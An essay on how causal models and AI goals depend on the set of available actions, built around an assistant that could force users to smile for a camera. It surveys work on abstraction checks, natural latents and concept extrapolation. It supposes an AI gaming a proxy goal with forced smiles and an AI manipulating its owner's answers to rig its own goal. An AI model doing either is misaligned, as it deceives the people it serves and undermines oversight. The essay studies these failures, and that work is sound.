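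A swap is symmetric between the two colours. It counts as an intervention on blue only because the other operations act on red, and if they acted on blue, it would count as an intervention on red. If a player gains the ability to add blue balls as well, neither colour causes the other for that player, although swapping works exactly as before. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this dependence on other actions may be worrying, but they see no way to avoid it when nobody can open the box.

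Their example of a rabbit hutch shows that a list of actions doesn't always determine the causal direction. The keeper can add or remove rabbits, change the amount of food, or give the rabbits an appetiser. If food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises total consumption but not consumption per rabbit, while the appetiser raises both, so consumption per rabbit causes total consumption. If food is short, the rabbits eat whatever there is. Adding rabbits then lowers consumption per rabbit without changing the total, while adding food raises both, so total consumption causes consumption per rabbit. The keeper has the same three actions in both cases, so validity would have to be indexed to the circumstances as well as the available actions.

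Jørgensen and colleagues instead object that, on their reading, the proposal accepts a causal graph only if, for each variable, some action changes how that variable responds to its causes. Consider a doctor's model in which a patient's age affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery. Doctors can choose the treatment, but they can't change the patient's age or how recovery depends on age and treatment. The model is useful for choosing a treatment because these stay fixed, yet the proposal would reject the model.

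Cohen also starts from actions. An agent acts, which changes the state of the world, and then a process runs and produces an outcome. In Cohen's main example, a robot arranges dominoes, pushes one and waits. An observer can predict whether a domino falls from whether its neighbour fell, and this still works after the robot removes dominoes elsewhere. But predicting the tenth domino from the first stops working once the robot removes one in between. Cohen calls a way of predicting a variable a mechanism if it keeps working after many other actions. A surgical intervention is an action that disables exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one.

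Cohen considers an abstract model accurate if it meets the commuting condition, with actions in place of interventions. But the set of actions can be much larger than any one agent's repertoire. For example, people can ask what would happen to the tides without the moon, although nobody knows how to remove it. Cohen calls actions like this "virtual actions" and is unsure which to admit, but suggests that perhaps only physically possible ones are of interest.

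### Does causation depend on agents?

In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued that the ordinary ideas of cause and effect are essentially connected to people's ability to intervene in the world. They compared causation to colour. On one familiar theory, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions, so the concept of red involves human sight. They argued that the concept of a cause involves human action in the same way.

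One objection is that "bringing something about" is already a causal idea, which makes the account circular. Menzies and Price replied that people learn the idea by example, because from an early age everyone has experienced doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, prefers a more modest project, which he calls philosophical anthropology. It tries to explain why creatures like us come to talk about causes, rather than what causation is. The circularity is then harmless, because a theorist can use causal words to describe how people acquired them.

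Another objection is that the theory makes causation depend on people. The Earth's orbit causes the seasons, though nobody can move the Earth, and it would still cause them if there were no people. Menzies and Price answered that a cause nobody can manipulate may resemble causes that people can. The philosopher James Woodward replied that this kind of resemblance is itself causal. A laboratory model of an earthquake is a good guide to real earthquakes only if the same causal processes operate in both.

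Woodward's own theory, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), keeps the link between causes and interventions but defines interventions without reference to people. An intervention on X overrides the usual causes of X, affects Y only through X, and is uncorrelated with other causes of Y. A comet that knocked the moon out of its orbit could meet these conditions, while a careless experiment might not. An intervention doesn't have to be something anyone can carry out, or even be physically possible, as long as there is some basis for saying what would happen if it occurred.

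Price argues that the two theories are closer than Woodward thinks, but that the "subjectivity" of the agency theory survives the criticism. According to *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018), the link with agency can't fully describe when people use causal language. The theory also has difficulty with claims about single events, such as what made a particular bridge collapse. Theories that connect causation with manipulation have been received differently inside and outside philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* attributes partly to different goals.

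Even if Menzies and Price are right, their theory gives little support to indexing validity to what each agent can do. It connects the concept of a cause with agency in general, and mislaying a screwdriver doesn't change which things are causes.

We can also make models relative to actions and still treat causal facts as objective. Once people agree on the variables and on how to set and measure each one, anyone who does the same experiment will get the same distribution of results. The two people who found opposite directions between the averages have nothing to disagree about, since each could predict what the other would find. People do need to agree on measurement, because if one person measures happiness by smiles and another by contentment, they are using the same name for two different variables.

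### From actions to interventions

An agent has actions, while a causal model has interventions, so any index to a repertoire needs a rule for translating one into the other. Jørgensen and colleagues list five requirements that such a rule might reasonably meet:

- D0: An action counts as an intervention on a variable only if that variable ends up behaving as the intervention specifies.
- D1: If an action's results match what the model predicts for some intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
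- D2: An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- D3: Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are in the set.
- D4: If an action makes variables depend on each other in a way that the model's graph rules out, it doesn't count as any intervention.

They prove that if D1 to D4 all hold, the model is impossible to refute. Suppose an action that changes the distribution of the variables counts as an intervention *d*.

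1. By D4, the results of the action fit the model's graph. The model therefore has some intervention *e* that predicts exactly those results, if necessary by replacing every equation at once.
2. Put *d* and *e* in the same intervention set. By D3 the action still counts as *d*, and by D1 it also counts as *e*.
3. By D2, the model predicts the same results for *d* as for *e*. The prediction for *d* was therefore correct.

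The researcher who was sure that A causes B followed this circular rule with her colleague. A rule that lets experiments count against a model must drop at least one of the four.

Giving up D1 allows a rule that recognises only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes, while giving up D2 allows a rule that counts an action that changes several variables as an intervention on each of them alone. Experiments can refute a model under either rule. But if the agent has many actions, either rule may leave a sensible set of variables with no valid model, because some actions are likely to affect several variables at once.

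The rule that derives counterparts from τ requires dropping D4. If "happy" means smiling, that rule classes a forced smile as do(H=1). In the assistant's old model, the work affects the user's return only through happiness. After forced smiles, every user counts as happy, but only those whose task went well return. The graph rules out this dependence of return on the work. Under D4, the forced smile would not count as an intervention, so this result would not refute the model.

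But the τ rule starts from do(S=1), which is already an intervention on the detailed model. Someone first had to decide that using the camera sets the smile and nothing else. A still more detailed model might settle that, but the same question would then arise about that model's interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction rests on an infinite regress of this kind. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, because engineers build a network to be a causal model and it is clear what it means to set a neuron's value.

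Another of their rules counts only the simplest action that would carry out an intervention. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke for a week to see how smoking affects the heart, and the participants start exercising hard to compensate. The results no longer show the effect of smoking alone, and one explanation is that smoking plus exercise isn't the simplest way to take up smoking.

Which model is simplest can depend on what the agent can do. In one example, a person can go to any of six positions, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 win a point, and the others lose one. A coarse model represents only the side and predicts that going left wins two times in three.

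- If the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left positions at random, the model is right.
- If it is the way with the fewest steps, the person goes to position 2, which is nearer than the other two, and always loses.

Now suppose somebody builds a slide to position 1. The slide becomes the quickest way to go left, and taking it always wins. The person can still walk to position 2, but doing so no longer counts as the intervention "go left". As in the urn example, a new action changes the interpretation of an old one.

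Two people may agree on everything an agent can do but disagree about whether its model is valid, because they interpret its actions by different rules.

### Three tests

#### Two agents with one goal

Two assistants are both instructed to make users happy, but only the newer one has a camera. If validity depends on which actions an agent can take, the old causal model is valid for the older assistant and invalid for the newer one. Both judgments can be true, just as a road map can be good enough for a driver but useless to a hiker.

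A goal that passes from one agent to another needs an abstraction that is valid for both. Suppose the older assistant hands a user over to the newer one with the message "make sure that H=1". In the older assistant's model, H=1 guarantees that the user will return, but the newer assistant can satisfy the message with a forced smile. People who give goals to machines are often in the older assistant's position, because the machine can do things that they can't.

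Combining the two lists of actions may not be enough. Suppose a vault opens only if two people turn their keys at the same moment, and each has one key. A model that leaves out the keys and predicts that the vault stays shut is exact for every action on either person's list, but it is wrong when the two turn their keys together.

#### Somebody else's action

The photographer now visits and makes one user in five smile, whether or not the task went well. If the assistant does nothing, 60% of users smile (the half who are content and a fifth of the rest), but only 50% return. If "happy" means smiling, the law that happy users return now fails, even though the assistant has the same three actions as before.

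A defender of the agent-relative index can reply that the photographer belongs in the detailed model. The assistant's interventions are the same, but their effects have changed. The commuting condition compares those effects with the high-level prediction, so the abstraction counts as invalid under the agent-relative index too.

That works if the photographer behaves predictably. But the photographer might respond to what the assistant does, for example by visiting more often when smiles are rare, much as the firms in Lucas's example responded to tax policy. The one-in-five figure would then change with the assistant's choices. If nobody can model those responses, it is safer to add do(S=1) to the intervention set, so that the model has to be right whatever the photographer does.

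#### Losing an action

If the camera breaks and the photographer stays away, the old model becomes valid again, since removing interventions can't make a valid model invalid. This seems right for prediction. If the occupant of the room with two bulbs loses the ladder, they can go back to the model with a single variable for both bulbs.

After losing the ladder, the occupant has only the old actions again. But if the occupant unscrewed a bulb first, the room is now dark twice as often as the old model predicts. The occupant can repair the model by changing its probabilities, but the new probabilities must account for the effect of an action that is no longer available.

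A goal shouldn't revert so easily. Suppose that while the camera worked, the assistant's owner decided that a forced smile doesn't count as happiness. Once the camera breaks, the decision no longer affects anything the assistant can do, so the assistant can leave the distinction out of its planning. But the owner hasn't changed their mind, and shouldn't have to decide again if someone repairs the camera.

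### Should a value change with the tools?

A natural objection to any such index is that what matters shouldn't change because someone acquires a tool. For example, if an assistant acquires a camera and a discontented user smiles for it, the user is no better off.

The objection doesn't count against indexing a description. Calling the old model valid for three actions and invalid for four only describes where its predictions hold. It doesn't imply anything about what is good for users.

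One argument against indexing the value itself to what the agent can do is that this gives the agent a reason to get rid of tools that make its goal harder to meet. Suppose an engineer wants to waste no energy that is useful with the tools at hand. If the engineer throws away the special pistons before letting the two kinds of argon mix, the mixing wastes nothing by this standard, but the people who wanted the energy are no better off.

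What an agent should do can change with what it is able to do, even if the underlying value stays the same. A bystander with a defibrillator ought to use it on someone whose heart has stopped, and a bystander without one has no such duty. But the duty exists because the person's life matters, and it matters just as much in both cases.

The objection also assumes that the value was definite before the tool arrived. If it was as open to interpretation as "happy" or "dead", a new tool may mainly force people to settle what the value is, rather than change it. The owner may have cared about contentment all along, and might say so at once if asked. But we could not learn this fact about the owner by indexing validity to what the assistant can do.

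The best set seems to depend on what the model is for. To choose its next action, the assistant needs a model that is valid for the actions it can take now, with other people's likely behaviour built into the detailed model. Whoever writes its goal should use a wider set, because the goal may outlast the present tools, pass to other agents, and have to work when outsiders interfere. A reasonable minimum is every action, by the assistant or anyone else, that the people involved can foresee. Using that set would have exposed the problem with smiles a month before the camera arrived, but it would still miss actions nobody has thought of. Requiring validity for every physically possible action would cover those in principle, but the goal might then need distinctions so fine that its author wouldn't recognise it.

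## How can a goal keep its meaning as the set of actions grows?

An owner who foresees that the assistant will get a camera could check the new action before allowing it, look for an abstraction that holds more widely, state the goal in terms likely to keep their meaning after the change, or refine the goal once it splits. Researchers have worked on all four approaches, though mostly to solve other problems.

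### Checking an action before use

The commuting condition suggests a simple procedure:

1. Interpret the new action as an intervention on the detailed model.
2. Predict its effects there and summarise them with τ.
3. Find the action's high-level counterpart and predict its effects in the high-level model.
4. Measure how far apart the two predictions are, and withhold the action if the distance is too large.

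If "happy" means smiling, the high-level model predicts that every user returns after a forced smile, when only half do. Total variation, a common measure of distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to the same event. Here it is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the owner should withhold the camera. If "happy" means content, forcing a smile corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model, and the distance is 0. The camera then passes the check. This is harmless because an assistant whose goal is contentment has no reason to incur a penalty for forcing smiles. An owner who hasn't decided what "happy" means can run the check under both readings and withhold the camera if either fails.

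In July 2026, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* compared more than thirty measures that might work for step 4. The researchers used ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a processor from the 1970s. For each system, they built a high-level model they knew was correct and deliberately broken versions of it. A good measure had to give the correct model a score of at most 0.10 and a broken one a score of at least 0.15.

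Measures that only compare the two models' ordinary behaviour were unreliable. The best measure was the researchers' own "causal abstraction error", which is the average distance between the two models' predictions over many random interventions. These include interventions on low-level variables that the high-level model leaves out, because leaving a variable out implies that it has no effect. If "happy" means smiling, the high-level model leaves out contentment. Disturbing contentment would change who returns, which would expose the fault before anyone had thought of forcing a smile.

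The researchers then built six small systems with faults that are hard to see, and ran each comparison 100 times. Only the causal abstraction error detected all six faults. Without the disturbances to omitted variables, it missed two.

One of the six has the same structure as the forced smile. In the true system, *x* determines both *m* = 2*x* + 1 and *y* = 3*x* + 2. In the faulty model, *m* causes *y*, by the equation *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5. If nobody intervenes on *m*, the true system and the faulty model always agree; for example, *x* = 1 gives *m* = 3 and *y* = 5. But if someone sets *m* to 0 while *x* is 1, *y* is still 5, but the faulty model predicts 0.5. If *x* is the work, *m* the smile and *y* the user's return, the faulty equation is the law that smiling users come back.

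In another, *m* can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but without intervention the system only produces 0 or 2. The output switches on when *m* reaches 2, but in the faulty model it switches on at 1. The model is wrong only when *m* is 1, so to find the fault a tester has to set *m* to a value the system never produces on its own.

About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the broken models almost every time, but rarer faults need more. One test used a neural network that ranks the items in a list, and a faulty model of it that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. With *n* items this happens one time in *n*, and detecting the fault 95% of the time took about 2.5*n* interventions. For the same 95% detection, a fault that shows up under one intervention in a thousand would need about 3,000.

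The error can also rise before a model fails completely, which gives some warning. In a thin simulated gas, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02. As the researchers packed the particles more tightly, the error rose steadily, and beyond about nine times the original density it was close to 1. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, stayed accurate for longer but had also failed by that density.

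As with the unevenly heated room, though, an average can hide a bad action. The assistant's three old actions each have an error of 0 and the forced smile has an error of 0.5, so the average is 0.125, which falls between the researchers' two cut-offs. With nine accurate actions and one forced smile, the average would be 0.05 and the model would pass. Scoring each new action separately is safer.

The main limit is that people can only check actions they have thought of, though they don't always need to think of the device that would carry them out. The assistant's detailed model has four yes-or-no variables, so there are only eight ways to set exactly one of them, including do(S=1). Somebody could have tried all eight before cameras existed. But hardly any coarse model would pass such a broad test, and some actions, like using the Whifnium pistons, work through variables that the detailed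 model lacks. Simulated systems have no missing variables, because a simulator's code completely describes what happens in it.

A poor abstraction can also pass the check. The researchers warn that someone could make a poor explanation score well by contriving a complicated enough map τ. The check also tests only predictions, so it would not detect a bad goal like the factory agent's.

### Abstractions that hold in many environments

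A designer could look for an abstraction that keeps working as conditions change, instead of checking actions one at a time. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) proposes a way to learn one from data. The paper defines an "environment" as the probability distribution of the outside factors. An exact transformation has to hold in one environment, and a uniform transformation in all of them. Felekis and colleagues aim for a requirement between these two, that the abstraction hold in every environment within a chosen distance of the one in the data.

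Their algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Estimate the outside factors in both models from the data.
2. Shift those factors, within a fixed budget, in whatever way makes the two models disagree most.
3. Adjust τ to reduce the disagreement, averaged over the listed interventions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until τ settles down.

On coloured images of digits with heavy noise, the best version had an average error of 48, compared with about 22,200 for the same method without the shifts. On data from battery manufacturing, the average errors were 268 and 320, but each had a standard deviation of more than 140. The robust method did slightly worse on clean data from the simpler systems because it is designed for the worst case.

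None of this protects against an intervention missing from the list. Suppose tasks become harder, so that the chance of one going well falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With the new figure put in, the assistant's old model is still right about all three old actions, and it would be right with any other figure. No model could be more robust to changes in the environment, but a forced smile still makes it wrong if "happy" means smiling.

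Felekis and colleagues tested a partly wrong intervention map ω by reassigning some low-level interventions to the wrong high-level ones. In a simulation of lung-cancer diagnosis, the best-tuned robust version had an error of 304, compared with 306 for the version without robustness. The robust version's error was 459 with the budget derived from their theory. The test used only interventions from the original list.

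New actions and new environments overlap somewhat. In Felekis and colleagues' models, each variable has its own outside factor, which is added to the effect of its causes. An unlisted action that pushes a variable up a little therefore looks just like a change in that factor. If smiles worked this way, forcing a discontented user to smile would be the same as changing the smile's outside factor from 0 to 1, and a large enough budget would cover it. But in the theory, the budget depends on how uncertain the present environment remains given the data, so it shrinks as data accumulate. A million records of spontaneous smiles would reduce the budget without making a camera any less likely.

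The method therefore does not rule out the camera when it is given only the old actions. The owner could add do(S=1) to the list, but would also have to supply the high-level counterpart of that action. To do so, the owner must already have decided whether forcing a smile counts as making someone happy.

### Variables that survive a change of description

*The Pointers Problem* explains why an AI can't find out what somebody values just by showing them pictures of possible outcomes and asking for a ranking. Pictures from a world where a genocide is taking place in a distant country may look just like pictures from a world without one, so a person might rank the two worlds equally despite much preferring the second. As *the pointers problem distilled* points out, an AI that relied on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of their values rather than the values themselves. The assistant's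 owner would have the same problem with photographs of smiling users.

The goal therefore has to refer to contentment itself. Nobody observes contentment directly, and the assistant's model may represent it quite differently from how the owner's model does. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that an unobserved variable in its model has an equivalent in another agent's model.

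Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with a different unobserved variable, or "latent". Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** Once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** Either X₁ or X₂ is enough by itself to work out the latent.

Temperature is an example, at least approximately. In a gas at equilibrium, anyone can estimate the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks. Once they know the temperature, measuring how the molecules move in one chunk gives them almost no further information about how the molecules move in the other.

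Suppose Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain of working out her latent from Bob's, whichever one Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The proof has two halves:

1. If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ both contain it. Everything they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.
2. Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent, or X₂, since each satisfies mediation trivially. For Alice's guarantee to cover both cases, her latent must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

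If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

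This helps when an agent learns a better theory. A goal stated in terms of a natural latent will have an equivalent in the new theory, as long as that theory makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and explains what connects them. This could prevent some ontological crises, although natural latents don't always exist.

The theorem does not solve the problem of new actions. In the assistant example, let X₁ be the smile and X₂ the return. Under the old actions, contentment is a natural latent because it determines both and either one reveals it. The smile and the quality of the work also meet both conditions, because all of these always agreed. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice can translate "content" into Bob's "smiling", which is the confusion the owner needs to avoid.

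When the assistant forces smiles, every user smiles, so a smile no longer carries any information about contentment. Redundancy fails because the smile and the return no longer have anything in common. The theorem still holds, but it concerns a single probability distribution. An intervention produces a different distribution, where the two conditions may not hold. So if an agent is to rely on natural latents when it acts, they also depend on an intervention set. Temperature has the same limitation. If someone puts a burner under one end of the gas, no single temperature can be read from both ends until the gas settles.

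Choosing which parts define the goal can help it keep its meaning. The camera affects neither the work nor the return, so contentment is still a natural latent over those two. If the owner defines the goal as what the work and the return have in common, a forced smile does not count towards it. If the owner used the smile and the return instead, the camera leaves the goal with nothing to refer to, and the assistant should treat it as undefined rather than achieved.

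Even the better definition works only until the agent can reach those parts. If a drug kept users content long enough to return, their return would no longer depend on the assistant's work. The owner could base the definition on more signs, such as reviews, complaints and tone of voice, so that the assistant would have to fake many of them at once. But strict redundancy requires every sign to reveal the latent, so faking a single sign would break the definition. The owner would need a looser rule, such as going by the majority of signs.

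### Refining a goal when it splits

Armstrong expects goals to split and looks for ways an agent could extend them sensibly, which he calls "concept extrapolation". One of the toy cases he described on AXRP is similar to the camera example. An AI gets rewards based on pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. It then gains the ability to change the writing, so it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong and colleagues turned this case into a benchmark in which a program must propose several candidates for what the reward was about.

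Armstrong thinks it is harder to get the right candidate onto the list than to choose it from the list. Suppose every training picture shows either a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could sort the pictures by any fragment of a curve, so hundreds of rules fit. Pictures of a 0 above a 1, even unlabeled, show which features can vary separately. A new action can also produce cases where features differ, such as the users in the camera example who smile without being content.

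To test whether a goal has split, *Reward splintering for AI design* weights each candidate goal by how simple it is and how well it fits the labelled cases. It measures conflict as the average of the best scores the agent could get by pursuing each candidate alone, minus the best score it could get by pursuing the weighted mixture. The result is zero if one action is best for every candidate.

With the penalties used earlier and equal weights, the measure is zero before the assistant gets the camera. Afterwards, the best score is 0.9 under the smile reading and 0.8 under the contentment reading, for an average of 0.85. The best action for the mixture is doing the task, which scores 0.8, so the measure is 0.05. The owner loses much more, 0.4, if the assistant wrongly pursues smiles. The measure reflects what the agent gives up by compromising, and the harm from choosing the wrong candidate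 can be much larger. The alarm threshold would have to be very low to catch this case.

#### Acting cautiously

When an agent's goal has split into several candidates, the agent can act conservatively across them. Armstrong suggests starting with an overcautious rule, such as a smoothed version of the worst-score rule, which judges each action by its lowest score under any candidate. The table compares the worst-score rule with a plain average, first with the usual penalty of 0.2 for doing the task and then with 0.6.

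| Action | Average, easy task | Worst, easy task | Average, hard task | Worst, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| do(W=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| do(S=1) | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When the task is easy, doing it ranks highest under both rules. When it is hard, forcing a smile ranks highest by average score, and doing nothing ranks highest by worst score. Caution therefore protects the user only if the rule gives enough weight to the reading under which the action is bad.

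Armstrong calls conservative combination a placeholder rather than a full method, and admits it works poorly when the candidate readings are exact opposites. If one reading counts every smile in favour and another counts every smile against, no action satisfies both. Armstrong expects such cases to be unusual, because people's values mostly trade off against one another. For example, nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers lead to a world with both art and people.

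Refining a goal also has consequences that refining a description does not. A psychologist might find it useful to put the happiness of people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, in a separate category. But if an AI's goal covers only "true happiness", and its designers define that to exclude these people, the AI may freely sacrifice their happiness for other ends. Armstrong therefore recommends asking why people value what the goal refers to. They value happiness as an inner state, so when smiles no longer match feelings, the goal should depend on the feelings, and the camera would not help the assistant achieve it.

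#### Asking people

The assistant could also ask its owner. Armstrong advises asking the question that best separates the plausible candidates. Here, that question is whether a discontented user who smiles counts as happy, and one honest answer would settle it.

Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap, partly because a capable AI could influence the answers. Suppose the assistant can predict that its owner will say yes to "Are smiling users happy?" and no to "Is a user who smiles only for the camera happy?" It can then choose its own goal by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong describes this as close to an AI rigging its own learning process and getting humans to approve the result.

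People can partly remedy this by labelling some example questions as manipulative and others as honest, so that the AI can keep to questions like the honest ones. But a powerful enough AI could still get any answer using questions that resemble the honest ones, and could influence future labels too. Armstrong concludes that people could then teach it nothing more. It would have to extend its values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra conservatism.

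Steering people's answers is itself a new action. The owner's answer is informative because it depends on what the owner wants. Once the assistant can set the answer directly, that is no longer true, which is the same problem the camera creates for the smile. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the part of an AI that chooses the questions should have different desires from the part that makes its other decisions.

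A simpler precaution is to ask which reading of "happy" is meant before the camera arrives. Until then, the assistant should do the task under either reading, so it gains nothing by steering the answer unless it is already planning for the camera.
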